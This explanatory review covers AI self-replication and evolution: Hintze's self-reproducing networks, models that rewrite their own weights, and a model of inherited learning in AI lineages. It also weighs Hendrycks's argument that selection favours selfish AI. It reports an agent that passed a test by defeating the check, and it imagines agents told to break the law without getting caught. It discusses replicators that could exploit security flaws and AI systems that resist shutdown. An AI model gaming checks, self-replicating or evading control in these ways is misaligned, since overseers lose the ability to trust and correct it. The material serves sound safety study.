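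Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. They measured how often Qwen2.5, a model with 7 billion weights, mentioned wolves in answers about favourite animals. The rate was 8.9 percent before the model learned from a teacher that favoured wolves. After training with LoRA, which learns a small correction to the weights, the rate reached 50.4 percent at the most favourable rank, but only if the model received the same opening instruction in training and testing. When the testers left that instruction out, the rate at that rank was 12.9 percent. The effect weakened when the rank was too low or too high, and it vanished when training adjusted all the weights.

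This makes subliminal learning an unreliable way to pass on a trait in open models. Companies may still need to account for it, because Cloud and colleagues found it consistently in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

Traits may also pass between models that do not share a base model. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* reports that Draganov and colleagues transferred biases between different model families through a dataset of concise answers. None of their defences could reliably detect the biases from the data. People who breed AI models by choosing training data can therefore pass on traits they cannot see in it, and would have to test the trained model's behaviour to find them.

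## Experiments in which language models train their own offspring

An AI agent that copies its own weights file replicates but cannot evolve, because identical copies have no variation for selection to act on. Arend Hintze, who studies artificial evolution at Dalarna University in Sweden, begins *Self-Replicating Language Models* with this point and compares exact copying with four other ways a language model could reproduce.

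| How the model reproduces | What offspring inherit | Source of variation | Cost of one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies its weights file | The exact weights | None | A file copy |
| Writes a text that trains a new model | The text | Errors in writing it | Training a small model |
| Writes a program that copies and alters its weights | The altered weights | Random changes to the weights | A file copy |
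| Teaches a new model from its own output | The text and part of the parent's knowledge | Errors in writing the text | Days on a powerful chip |
| Copies its weights and fine-tunes the copy | The weights and a collection of training text | Changes to the collection | One fine-tuning run |

Other researchers had already shown that agents can copy their weights. Hintze tested the next three methods and left the last one untested.

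### A text that trains the next model

The text in the second method serves once as instructions and once as something to copy, like von Neumann's tape. Hintze calls this text the genome.

1. A sandbox called "the box" runs the genome as a program, which builds a small neural network with random weights and trains it to recite the genome.
2. The box prompts the trained network, which writes out the genome one character at a time.
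3. The box runs whatever the network wrote as the next genome.

The network picks each character at random according to the probabilities it has learned, and the wrong characters it sometimes picks are the mutations. The offspring's weights start from scratch, so training corresponds to growth in an animal. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the training of commercial AI as development and whole trained models as the things that evolve.

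In earlier systems, something other than the evolving models did the copying. In *Nature-Inspired Population-Based Evolution of Large Language Models* (2025), an outside algorithm mixes, mutates and selects the weights of existing models. In *DARWIN* (2026), a commercial model rewrites the training code of much smaller ones, and a central controller keeps the best performers. Hintze's networks, by contrast, write the text from which the box makes their offspring.

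The simplest genome had 1,791 characters and built a network with about 1.2 million weights. A network that got each character right 99.98 percent of the time would copy this text exactly in about 70 percent of attempts. In three successive generations, 14, 15 and 14 of 20 offspring were exact copies. The others could not reproduce, because random changes break this code as easily as they break a computer virus. One mutant saved its network under a misspelled name that the box did not look for. Hintze then added about a thousand characters of comments, which the computer ignores. A mutation there turned "ever" into "evs.", and all 20 of the mutant's offspring inherited it.

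Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrote these genomes and ran the experiments under Hintze's direction. To test whether other models could do the same, Hintze gave them a description of the box and up to five attempts. Five of nine flagship models wrote a genome whose offspring reproduced in turn, as did two of seven freely downloadable models with 14 to 32 billion weights. The provider's content filter blocked the request to Opus 5.5. Eighteen models, most of them smaller, ran on local machines and all failed, but they were compressed, which may have made them worse programmers.

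The replicators therefore had a designer, and they depend on the box to run, train and sample them. Hintze compares the box to the cell that a virus infects, and points out that no organism supplies everything it needs. The comparison is fair with respect to evolution, since Lewontin's conditions do not require replicators to be independent. But such a network could not spread outside the box unless something else ran, trained and sampled it.

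### Selection for accurate copying

To test whether selection could improve a replicator, Hintze needed one that copied itself poorly but could survive mutations. A new genome had 48 lines of simple arithmetic that together set the network's width, its learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) and a few other settings. Damage to a line changed a setting a little without breaking the program. The starting settings were so poor that only about 5.5 percent of offspring were exact copies.

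Each of 100 networks received a budget of 40 trillion arithmetic operations. Training used C trillion of them, and each offspring cost one trillion more, so a working network left

k = 40 − C

offspring, rounded down. The original type spent 15.6 trillion on training and left 24. The box pooled all the offspring and drew 100 at random for the next generation, without checking whether they worked.

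After 16 generations, 92 percent of offspring were exact copies. Most of the improvement came from two mutations, each of which deleted a line break and so disabled two of the arithmetic lines. The first made the network slightly wider. Training then took more computation, so a carrier left 21 offspring instead of 24, but 12 of them were exact copies, compared with 2 for the original. The second multiplied the learning rate by 2.5, and its carrier made 21 exact copies out of 25. All 88 working networks in the last generation carried both mutations. The population had nearly died out early on, with only 7 to 12 working networks in each of generations 1 to 3. This was a single run, so it shows that such improvement is possible but not how often to expect it.

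An earlier experiment shows how much depended on the budget rule. Hintze chose parents only by how little compute their training had used, without checking whether their offspring worked. A mutant with wrecked settings hardly trained at all, so it used very little compute and took 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in generation 18.

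### What selection keeps and what drifts

Following populations for hundreds of generations took too much computation, so Hintze next followed three single lineages. At each step a few offspring competed, and the best one replaced the parent, even if the parent was better.

The first lineage carried a shortened version of *Moxon's Master*, Ambrose Bierce's story about a chess-playing machine that kills its inventor. Fitness depended on copying accurately with little computation, and keeping the story did not improve fitness. In 300 steps the story lost its title and two long passages, shrinking from 2,141 characters to 1,282. Over the same steps, the computation needed for a copy fell from 60 trillion operations to 2.6 billion. The lineage had lost its attention layer, the part of a language model that relates each word to earlier ones. Reciting one fixed text requires only storing which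 character belongs in each position, so selection for copying with less computation removed much of what made the network a language model.

The second lineage carried 100 questions with answers, and its networks could answer all of them at the start. The networks got no reward for knowing the answers. After 300 steps, 26 of the 100 lines had mutated, and the network answered 84 questions correctly. One question was now about "Sporo played at Wimbledon".

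Only the third lineage had a task to solve. A simulated agent had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones, using four sensors with a blind spot between them. It could not tell the sizes apart from a single sensor reading, so it had to remember earlier ones. A table of 64 letters in the genome controlled its movements and memory. The original table succeeded in 47.5 percent of trials, and the best possible table without memory would succeed in 77.5 percent. The lineage passed 77.5 percent within 8 steps and solved the task perfectly at step 107, after an hour and a quarter on one graphics chip.

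It adapted so quickly because its genome contained a mutation device. During training, the program replaced each letter of the table at random about one time in sixteen, so the network learned to predict those letters with low confidence and everything else with high confidence. About 4 of the 64 letters then changed in each offspring, while the copying code stayed mostly intact. Some disease-causing bacteria also concentrate mutations in particular stretches of DNA. Selection did not protect the device, and at step 97 a mutation left it unable to write three of the twelve letters it used.

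Hintze warns that a tiny replicator selected to exploit a security weakness, instead of to catch blocks, is within reach. The experiment supports only part of that warning, because an ordinary evolutionary program that mutated the same 64 letters without a language model improved about as fast. An attacker would therefore gain little from the language model unless the model's ability to reproduce were useful in itself.

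### Why exact copying wins

In the third method, the network writes a program that copies the parent's weights and changes a few at random, which takes less computation than training a new network for every offspring. The weights are the genome, and the text matters only for what it does during one generation. The networks had 10,761 weights, and their text held both the copying program and a table for the block-catching task. Hintze evolved 100 populations of 100 networks at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. The highest rate changed about one weight per copy, while the lowest changed any weights in only about one copy in 30.

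The populations started at 50 percent accuracy on the task. By the end, working networks averaged 57 to 60 percent, and the best reached 77 percent. At the highest mutation rate, 75 of the 100 populations died out because harmful changes accumulated faster than selection removed them. Code made up 1,430 of the text's 2,030 characters, so a change to the text usually damaged the ability to copy.

Another 12 populations at that rate stopped mutating. In each, almost every working network had come to add the same two characters to the line that altered the weights. These characters turned the rest of the line into a comment, so from then on the networks made perfect copies.

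Selection favours networks that never mutate because they lose no offspring to harmful mutations. If mutation breaks 10 percent of a network's offspring, a network that never mutates leaves 1/0.9, or 1.11, times as many working offspring. If it starts as one network in 100 and survives the first few generations, its type will make up half the population after about 44 generations. A mutating lineage can still spread instead if it finds an improvement soon enough, since handling one more trial multiplied fitness by 1.2. But progress had stalled, so such improvements were evidently rare.

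Selection lowers mutation rates in organisms too, but only to a point. Copying more accurately takes more energy and time, and once mutations are rare enough, the benefit of making them rarer is too small for selection to overcome chance. A computer copies a file perfectly without using extra energy or time, so a machine lineage can reach a mutation rate of zero and stay there. Hintze tried to prevent this by giving a fitness of 0 to every offspring identical to its parent. All 80 populations tested under that rule died out.

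This trade-off may be less severe for large models. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) randomly changed the weights of trained language models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. These changes rarely improved small models, but the share that helped on a given task rose steadily with model size. This weakens the case that large models would melt down as Hintze's tiny ones did. However, the changes that helped most on one task tended to hurt on others, and a replicator must keep its ability to copy itself.

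The size of the effect is also in doubt. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) tried 300 random changes to each model's weights on school mathematics problems and kept the 20 that scored best. On new problems, only a fifth of those 20 still helped on average, and in 6 of the 18 models none did. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) obtained similar gains without changing the weights, by adding fixed random numbers to the model's output scores, so the gains may provide little evidence about the weights.

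A model can also change its weights deliberately. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), Fan, He and colleagues gave a model with 27 billion weights access to those weights and to its marked answers to practice problems. They blocked the usual training methods, so the model had to reason about which weights to change and test the result. Its best edit raised its score on 490 new mathematics problems from 57.2 to 63.8 percent. Versions with 4 and 9 billion weights made only edits that broke them, and the 2-billion version made none. In *Self-WSP* (2026), a model raised its score on school mathematics from 11.8 to 61.0 percent, and none of the selected edits changed more than 0.2 percent of the weights.

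Deliberate editing changes the trade-off because a model that tests its edits can avoid passing on harmful ones. In five of the first eight sessions that Fan and colleagues ran with a final check, the model discarded its edit and stayed as it was. A lineage that worked this way could copy itself exactly whenever it found no improvement. The experiment did not produce such a lineage, because every session started from the original weights.

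### Teaching a real language model

Hintze's networks had learned little beyond their own genome. A commercial model has learned too much to fit into a text that it could recite, so in the fourth method the parent trains the child. The parent was Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest general-purpose language models, with 0.6 billion weights. It was too small to write a working genome, so Hintze fine-tuned it to recite one. The genome makes the parent generate a large body of text, then trains a new network to match the parent's probabilities for each next word in that text and to recite the genome.

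The child learned the genome far sooner than it learned what its parent knew. After 2 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one), 13 of the 16 genomes it wrote worked, and 11 were exact copies. To measure knowledge, Hintze used seven standard tests and calculated

recovery = (child's score − chance) / (parent's score − chance)

where chance is the score from guessing. If guessing scores 25 percent and the parent 65, a child that scores 39 has a recovery of 0.35. The average at 2 billion tokens was 0.36, or about a third of the parent's margin. The child did best on science questions that came with a supporting paragraph and recovered nothing on the hardest science test. It answered 28 of 100 factual questions, compared with 79 for its parent, and completed 39 percent of its attempts at easy programming exercises, compared with 81.

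The losses would probably accumulate over generations, as in model collapse. Hintze's best-fitting curve for the share of the parent's margin that a child recovers levels off at about 41 percent however much text the child reads, although a straight line fits the data equally well. If every generation recovered 41 percent, grandchildren would keep about 17 percent of the original margin and great-grandchildren 7 percent.

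Hintze trained one grandchild, using a genome written by a child trained on 800 million tokens. The genome's settings limited the grandchild's training to 100 million tokens, and none of its offspring worked. The small networks produced grandchildren that could reproduce, but the real language model has not yet done so.

Training the child on 2 billion tokens took about two days on a rented H200, a data-centre chip, and cost $100 to $200. On an RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card, it took three days. Training a child on 10 billion tokens would take 10 to 16 days, and according to the fitted curves, that child would answer about 57 of the 79 questions its parent can answer. Training 100 such children would occupy one consumer card for about four and a half years.

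That figure covers a single generation. Sixteen generations, as in the experiment with small networks, would take about 70 years on one card but less than nine months on 100 cards. The computation required therefore rules out an amateur or a single escaped model with little hardware, the cases that concerned Hintze. A company with thousands of chips could do it, but would still have little reason to teach a child from scratch when it can copy the weights.

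### Copying the weights and training the copy

The untested method avoids the main weaknesses of the other four. Each child would receive an exact copy of its parent's weights and then fine-tune itself on text that it also inherits and alters. Copying would preserve the parent's knowledge, and a mistake in the training text would seldom be fatal, unlike a mistake in code.

Hintze calls this "Lamarckian self-modification" and places it outside Darwinian evolution, but Lewontin's conditions allow any mechanism of inheritance, including a Lamarckian one.

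The closest experiment is Gilestro (2026), *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, which ran three lineages of a model with 1.5 billion weights for six generations. In each generation, a child inherited its parent's adapter (a LoRA correction to the shared weights) and trained it further on one new skill and some examples of the old ones. The lineages kept what they had learned, and their average score over six skills reached 0.80, the same as one model trained on all six.

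Gilestro also tested mixing lineages. When each child had to average its adapter with one from another lineage in every generation, the score fell to 0.27. Averaging with the lineage's own ancestor from three generations earlier lowered the score less, to 0.66. In another version, the best lineage replaced the worst after each generation. This selection raised the average score early on but hardly changed the final average, which was 0.804 with selection and 0.796 without.

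The experiment's design may explain why selection had only a small effect. Every lineage eventually learned the same six skills, from a syllabus people had set in advance, and reached the limit of what one adapter could hold. In Hintze's untested method, the training text would vary and pass from parent to child, so lineages could end up with different skills, giving selection more variation to act on.

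Models in a lineage can share identical weights and still differ in the text they carry. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), 20 agents ran on the same model and differed only in their standing instructions. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using an altered copy of another agent's instructions. Copies can also pass on learning through notes. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* reports that when copies of a model with 9 billion weights read notes left by their predecessors, their success rate rose from 45 to 84 percent by the fifth generation.

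## How much inherited learning speeds up adaptation

When copies of an AI model work from notes that earlier copies left, each generation can start where the last one stopped. Lo and Zhao calculated how many generations this could save in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (November 2026). In their main example, a population that can improve only through natural selection needs about 145 generations to recover from a sudden change in its environment. A population that also inherits what its members learn needs about 22, and adding a search for better versions of itself reduces this to about 6.

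### What the wrong behaviour costs

In a simple model, each member of a lineage prepares for either a wet year or a dry one, and all members face the same weather. Members who prepare for the right weather have m offspring each, and the rest have none. If a share f of the lineage prepares for a wet year, the lineage's size is multiplied by m × f in a wet year and by m × (1 − f) in a dry one. A lineage that always prepares for wet years dies out in the first dry one, even if dry years are rare. Lo and Zhao show that a lineage grows fastest in the long run when f equals p, the chance of a wet year.

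Any other value of f costs the lineage some growth. The loss per generation, measured in natural logarithms, is

loss = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when f equals p. When f is close to p, it grows with the square of the gap between them, so halving the gap cuts the loss to about a quarter. The wealth of a gambler who bets on the wrong odds grows more slowly in a similar way.

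In the example, the chance of a wet year rises permanently from 0.4 to 0.6. Nearly everyone belongs to an old lineage that still has f = 0.4, while one member in 10,000 belongs to an adapted lineage that already has f = 0.6. The adapted lineage's average log growth rate is now higher by 0.6 log(0.6/0.4) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.6), or 0.081 per generation, a difference Lo and Zhao call Δ. This means it grows about 8 percent more per generation, on average, than the old lineage.

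### Three speeds of recovery

With selection alone, neither lineage changes its behaviour, so the population improves only as the adapted lineage replaces the old one. In the long run, the old lineage's share and the gap between the population's average behaviour and the best behaviour are both multiplied by e^(−Δ) each generation. The loss depends on the square of this gap, so it falls at a rate of 2Δ.

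With inherited learning, members of the old lineage also adjust their behaviour and pass the adjustment on. Each generation closes a fraction λ of the remaining gap, so the squared gap shrinks at a rate of −2 log(1 − λ) per generation.

With self-directed search, the old lineage also produces n variants of itself in each generation. Each variant closes a random share of the gap, between 0 and ρ. An outside evaluator keeps the variant closest to the best behaviour, and that variant then learns as before. Search adds 2G to the rate, where G is the average of −log(1 − ρU) and U is the highest of n random numbers between 0 and 1.

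Lo and Zhao set λ to 0.10, ρ to 0.5 and n to 1, and averaged the results over 200,000 simulated histories. They chose the parameter values for illustration and did not base them on measurements of AI systems.

| Mechanism | Long-run rate | Rate in the example | Long-run fall in the loss per generation | Generations until 1 percent of the loss remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection alone | 2Δ | 0.162 | 15% | 145 |
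| Inherited learning | −2 log(1 − λ) | 0.211 | 19% | 22 |
| Inherited learning and search | −2 log(1 − λ) + 2G | 0.824 | 56% | 6.2 |

Selection takes more than six times as long as inherited learning, although their long-run rates are close. Most of the difference is the time the adapted lineage takes to become common, because the average behaviour hardly changes until then. At an advantage of 0.081 per generation, the lineage needs about 114 generations to grow from one member in 10,000 to half the population. Every tenfold reduction in its starting share adds about 28 generations. If no member starts with the right behaviour, selection has nothing to spread and the population never adapts.

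Learning avoids this delay because it doesn't require replacing the old lineage. If each generation closes a tenth of the remaining gap, about a tenth of the gap is left after 22 generations, and therefore about a hundredth of the loss. The result is almost the same whether the adapted lineage started as one member in 10,000 or did not exist.

Extra variants help less and less. In the example, ten variants per generation cut the time from 6.2 generations to 3.9, and twenty cut it only to about 3.7, because no variant can close more than half of the gap. If a variant could close the whole gap, G would equal 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n. This sum has no upper limit but grows slowly, so 10,000 variants would add only about ten times as much to the rate as one variant would.

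Variants also cost money. If each costs a twentieth as much as a generation of learning, the cheapest number of variants is nine when a variant can close the whole gap, five when it can close half and three when it can close a fifth. Unless speed matters more than cost, it is therefore better to try fewer variants on harder problems.

These results are measured in generations, which differ enormously in length. Bacteria that divide every 20 minutes go through 145 generations in two days. A company that released a new model every two months would take more than three and a half years to go through 22 generations. Agents that rewrite only their scaffolds, such as AIDE², can try about a dozen new versions a day.

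### When a little learning is worse than none

Inherited learning has a higher long-run rate than selection only if

λ > 1 − e^(−Δ)

In the example, λ must exceed 0.078, so the chosen value of 0.10 is only just high enough. At λ = 0.01, the population with inherited learning takes 223 generations to adapt, compared with 145 for selection alone. Learning this slow delays adaptation because it makes the two lineages more alike. The adapted lineage loses its advantage long before it can take over, while the old lineage is still far from the best behaviour.

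But the condition concerns the very long run, and it is too strict when the adapted lineage is rare. A value of λ = 0.05 fails the condition, but the formula gives about 45 generations for the loss to fall to 1 percent of its initial value, less than a third of the time selection takes. Selection would catch up only when very little loss remained.

The model also simplifies by leaving out mutation, so selection can spread only behaviour that already exists. The environment changes only once. Lo and Zhao keep λ, ρ and the number of variants fixed, which leaves out Good's intelligence explosion. The most important assumption is that learning and search always move behaviour in the right direction.

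### Adapting to the wrong target

Lo and Zhao relaxed that assumption by giving the evaluator a wrong target. It rewards a behaviour p̃ instead of the true best behaviour, p, and learning also moves towards p̃. They proved that the old lineage then approaches p̃ exactly as fast as it would have approached p, and that more variants get it there sooner. The evaluator's scores improve just as they would with a correct target. But the true loss stops at

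p log(p/p̃) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − p̃))

and neither learning nor search can reduce it further. It disappears only because the adapted lineage, which has kept the right behaviour, grows slightly faster and eventually takes over. This correction proceeds at twice the value of the formula, so the smaller the evaluator's error, the longer the correction takes.

If the evaluator in the example rewards 0.55 instead of 0.6, the old lineage comes close to 0.55 within a few generations and then loses about 0.005 per generation, or 6 percent of its original loss. With such a small advantage, the adapted lineage would need about 1,800 generations to grow from one member in 10,000 to half the population. If the evaluator rewards 0.3, which is worse than the original behaviour, the loss more than doubles to 0.19, and the adapted lineage reaches half the population in about 50 generations. Selection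 therefore removes large errors fairly quickly but can leave small ones in place for a very long time.

This correction also depends on a lineage that the evaluator does not steer. If developers trained every lineage against the same flawed test, none would keep the right behaviour for selection to spread. As an example of a flawed test, Lo and Zhao cite one from the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments, which a descendant passed by defeating the check.

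In this theorem, the "right" behaviour is the one that makes a lineage grow fastest. Selection restores that behaviour, which may not be what people wanted from the system. Lo and Zhao recommend that people scrutinise evaluation criteria independently, test improvements against real outcomes before keeping them, and retain the power to reject them.

### Robots that inherit their parents' skills

Experiments with simulated robots help check the model because the robots learn by trial and error, which can go wrong. In *Lamarck's Revenge* (2023), Luo, Miras and colleagues evolved robots built from up to ten blocks and hinges. Each robot had 40 simulated seconds to reach two target points in order. Both its body and its brain, a set of numbers that controls the hinges, could evolve.

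Each newborn robot had 280 trials in which to improve its brain. In the Darwinian version, the robot's offspring received a mutated copy of the brain settings their parent was born with. In the Lamarckian version, the program first wrote the learned settings back into the robot's genes. Luo and colleagues made this possible by giving every possible hinge position its own place in a table of 6,160 numbers, so it was clear where to store each learned setting.

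Populations of 50 robots evolved for 30 generations, with 25 offspring per generation, and the team repeated the experiment 20 times. The Lamarckian populations finished with an average fitness about 25 percent higher than the Darwinian ones. They reached the Darwinian populations' final level around generation 14, so stopping there would have saved roughly half of the trials. Their newborns also performed better before any learning, so the inherited settings were useful even without further training.

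The gain is much smaller than in Lo and Zhao's example, partly because the Darwinian robots did learn and only failed to pass on what they learned, which makes them closer to a population with a Baldwin effect. Lo and Zhao's Darwinian population does not learn at all, so their example combines the value of learning with the value of inheriting what was learned, whereas the robot experiment measures the value of inheritance alone.

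The Lamarckian system adapted faster, but its offspring resembled their parents more closely, and the variety of bodies in the population shrank more quickly. This could leave a population stuck with a good solution when a better one exists. Luo and colleagues mention earlier studies outside robotics in which Lamarckian methods improved quickly but risked this outcome.

### When the parents' lessons are out of date

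The robots in that experiment lived in an unchanging arena, and Luo and colleagues warned that inheritance might backfire if conditions changed quickly. Luo, Miras and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Lamarckian Inheritance Improves Robot Evolution in Dynamic Environments* by switching the ground between flat and rugged. Over 30 generations, the ground changed five times, twice or not at all, depending on the set-up. The team ran each of the six set-ups ten times.

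The Lamarckian robots did better in all six. Their lead was largest, about 33 percent, when the ground started rugged and changed five times. When the ground changed from flat to rugged, their fitness dropped suddenly but recovered in the next generation. The Darwinian robots kept declining for another generation or two and then struggled to recover. The team also built the best robots and tested them on real ground, where the Lamarckian robots lost about 35 percent of their simulated performance and the Darwinian ones about 47 percent.

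However, the Lamarckian robots had more trouble transferring their skills from flat to rugged ground than from rugged to flat, which suggests that the skills they learned on flat ground were too specialised. Walking on flat and rugged ground still have a lot in common, so a harsher test would use an environment where the parents' skills are harmful.

In *Lamarckian Inheritance in Dynamic Environments*, De Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen (2026) evolved simulated soft robots in three settings. They used populations of 100 for 100 generations, ran each set-up 20 times, and gave each robot 50 attempts to learn to move.

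- Random rugged ground that changed to varying degrees between generations. Inherited learning helped at every degree of change, though most when the ground stayed the same.
- Flat ground on which the goal switched between left and right every generation, with nothing to tell the robots which way to go. Here the Darwinian robots did better, because the Lamarckian ones were born with skills for the wrong direction.
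- The same ground, but with a sensor that indicated the direction of the goal. Inherited learning was better again. Over several generations, the Lamarckian robots came to use the sensor to move either way, while it did not help the Darwinian ones.

De Bruin and colleagues concluded that inherited learning does worse only when changes are both conflicting, so that the old skill is harmful, and unpredictable, so that the robot cannot tell which skill to use. An earlier experiment described by Thomsen and Rasmussen fits this pattern. Neural networks had to distinguish food from poison while the two sometimes changed places, and the networks that inherited none of their parents' learning adapted best. *A Model for the Generation and Transmission of Variations in Evolution* (2013) shows mathematically that passing on acquired traits becomes more favourable the more the offspring's environment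 resembles the parents'.

Suppose the best behaviour alternated between 0.4 and 0.6 every generation, and each generation were born with exactly the behaviour that had suited its parents. The lineage would always have the wrong behaviour and, by Lo and Zhao's formula, would lose 0.081 per generation. A lineage that learned nothing and stayed at 0.5 would lose only 0.020.

An AI model often has something like the direction sensor, because its instructions can specify its task. A model can therefore inherit conflicting skills and choose between them, as long as the instructions distinguish the situations. The danger is greater when conditions change in a way the model cannot detect, such as when a fact it learned in training is out of date and nothing in its input indicates this.

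### What inheritance adds and what it costs

Thomsen and Rasmussen simulated three types of agents to separate the benefit of learning from the benefit of inheriting what was learned. They gave each agent a string of ten binary digits and scored it by how many matched a string that described the environment. Agents with higher scores gathered resources faster and so reproduced sooner. Darwinian agents changed only through copying errors. Baldwinian and Lamarckian agents could also flip a digit during their lives and flip it back if their resource income fell. Baldwinian agents passed on the digits they were born with, while Lamarckian agents passed on their current ones.

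In 20 runs, the environment changed at random every 100 time steps. Darwinian agents, which did not learn, scored 0.52 on average, barely above the 0.5 that random digits would score, so selection alone achieved almost nothing between changes. Baldwinian agents, which learned but did not pass on what they learned, averaged 0.60. Lamarckian agents, which learned and also inherited what their parents had learned, averaged 0.67. Learning therefore accounted for slightly more than half of the 0.15 gain over the Darwinian agents, and inheritance of learning accounted for the rest.

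Inherited learning was slower than both alternatives in a constant environment when one act of learning cost nearly as much as reproducing, or when agents hardly ever tried anything new. Thomsen and Rasmussen also let the three types compete directly, assuming that an agent able to learn and pass on its learning costs more to reproduce. When a Baldwinian agent cost at least 1.2 times as much as a Darwinian one, and a Lamarckian agent at least 1.2 times as much as a Baldwinian one, the types that cost less to reproduce won in environments that changed often and drastically. Thomsen and Rasmussen had expected the Lamarckian agents to do best there, and those agents did win when the costs were equal.

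The choice of comparison can also make the benefit look larger than it is. *Inherited Learning in an Artificial Ecology* (Wu, Li and Yu, 2026) simulated individuals that could rest, harvest food or divide on a grid of 1,024 sites. Each learned which of these actions worked well in 128 situations, and offspring inherited some of what their parent had learned. To test whether the learning itself mattered, the researchers replaced the inherited changes with random ones of the same overall size and measured how long each population took to fill at least 95 percent of the grid.

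| What offspring inherited | Populations that filled the grid | Average time in rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in the direction the parent had learned | 20 of 20 | 2,290 |
| Random changes, but in the same situations and of the same size in each | 18 of 20 | 7,160 |
| Random changes scattered over all situations | 2 of 20, or none, depending on the method | Not comparable |

The average for the group with 18 successful populations includes its two failures, which Wu and colleagues counted as 20,000 rounds, the length of a run. Inherited learning seems to decide whether a population succeeds at all when compared with scattered changes, but against the fairer control it mainly makes success about three times as fast. In a separate experiment, the team erased the preferences that newborns had inherited, and only 6 of 20 populations filled the grid. Much of the benefit therefore came from offspring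 not having to learn again.

Wu and colleagues could also reverse the ranking by changing when new learning stopped being inherited, for example after a fixed time instead of a fixed number of changes. They cite *A Fresh Look at Lamarckian Evolution and the Baldwin Effect* (2026) for cases where learning without inheritance did better even though the goal never changed.

Thomsen and Rasmussen's assumptions about the resources needed to pass on learning do not fit AI models. Copying a file of trained weights takes no more resources than copying an untrained file of the same size, so models that pass on their learning need not reproduce more slowly.

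## Whether selection among AI systems favours selfish ones

Inherited learning lets a lineage adapt quickly to whatever its environment rewards, which helps people only if the environment rewards behaviour that people want. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argued that it mostly will not. He expects competition to spread AI systems that advance themselves at human expense, even if nobody designs them to. His critics reply that selection among AI systems differs from natural selection because people can choose which systems to reproduce.

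### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks's conclusion is that the most influential future AI systems will tend to be selfish. It rests on three claims.

- Competition between companies and between states will make natural selection a dominant force in AI development, stronger than developers' safety measures.
- Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.
- The conditions under which evolution produces altruism will not protect people from AI systems.

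Hendrycks illustrates the effect of competition with two imagined companies. One tells its AI agent never to break the law, and the other tells its agent not to get caught. The agent with the looser rule can do everything the other can and a few things more, so it will sometimes earn more. Rivals copy the agent that earns more, and the looser rule spreads although no company set out to build an agent that breaks the law. Companies also drop human checks that slow their agents down, especially after months without a mistake.

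The link between selection and selfishness comes from biology. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mother is then ready to mate sooner. A gene for kindness to all cubs would spread less than a gene for killing rivals' cubs. Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it increases a system's own propagation, often at others' expense, whether or not the system intends anything.

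Altruism does evolve, and biologists explain it mainly by kinship, reciprocity and group selection. A gene for helping relatives spreads if

r × b > c

where c is what helping costs the helper in offspring, b is what the recipient gains, and r is how closely the two are related (one-half for full siblings). Exact copies of an AI model have an r of 1, so selection can favour a copy that sacrifices itself for others whenever they gain more than it loses. A person and an AI model have an r of zero, so no benefit to the person is large enough. Kinship would therefore encourage AI systems to help one another.

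Reciprocity works only while each side has something to offer. Selfish people still depend on other people, but Hendrycks expects that AI systems eventually won't depend on people. Group selection favours groups that cooperate well, and would protect people only if groups that included them did better than groups of machines. Hendrycks doubts that including people would keep helping a group, just as adding toddlers to a jury of adults does not improve its verdicts.

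These mechanisms may well fail to protect people, but Hendrycks's definition of selfishness weakens the rest of the argument. He says an AI system that takes over a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, which restates the argument, also counts an AI system as selfish if it helps people build more intelligent but less understandable successors. Tractors would be selfish in this sense, since they spread by replacing farm workers. The conclusion that selection favours selfish AI systems is alarming mainly if those systems also deceive people, seek power and resist shutdown, and that needs separate evidence.

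Hendrycks's confidence has also varied. In the 2023 paper, he concluded that evolutionary forces "could" give the most influential AI agents selfish tendencies. In slides from the following year, he called some misalignment "inevitable given natural selection", but he also wrote only that selection "may" be a dominant force (Hendrycks, 2024).

### Whether competition makes technology less safe

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that competition has made some dangerous technologies safer. Airlines compete partly on safety because passengers care about it. After the 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures at Pan Am, the settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power became safer as it spread, and its death rate per unit of energy is now among the lowest of any source. In both industries, customers, regulators and courts punished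 unsafe products.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI differs from reactors in two ways. Engineers can list how a reactor might fail and guard against each failure, but a general-purpose AI system can fail in far more ways. Engineers also understand reactors much better than neural networks. Hendrycks argues that competition favours riskier designs, and cites the move from hand-written programs to neural networks that nobody can fully explain.

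Boudry and Friederich answer that breeders have always worked without understanding their material. Farmers improved crops for thousands of years without knowing about DNA, although some potato varieties turned out to be poisonous. They also think a widely used AI system will face many tests and regulations, which add selection pressures that people have chosen.

The comparison with airlines shows that competition need not erode safety if customers notice the danger. A crash is public, and the airline bears part of the cost. But an AI system that cuts corners unnoticed may cost its owner nothing for years, and military rivals have less reason than airlines to publish their failures.

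### Selection by breeders

Boudry and Friederich's main objection is that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He argues that AI systems will evolve because they meet Lewontin's conditions, which are broad enough to cover dog breeding as well as evolution in the wild. But he bases his prediction that they will be selfish on cases in which nobody was doing the selecting.

Boudry and Friederich make the difference precise using Godfrey-Smith's idea of "Darwinian spaces". A population can be more or less Darwinian in several respects, such as how accurately its members copy themselves and whether their success depends on their own features or on luck. AI development is an atypical case in at least three respects.

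- Lineages mix. Companies borrow ideas from one another, so descent looks more like a tangle than a branching tree.
- Changes can be large. Engineers may replace a whole design at once, while organisms mostly change in small steps.
- People foresee some effects of a change and decide which results to keep.

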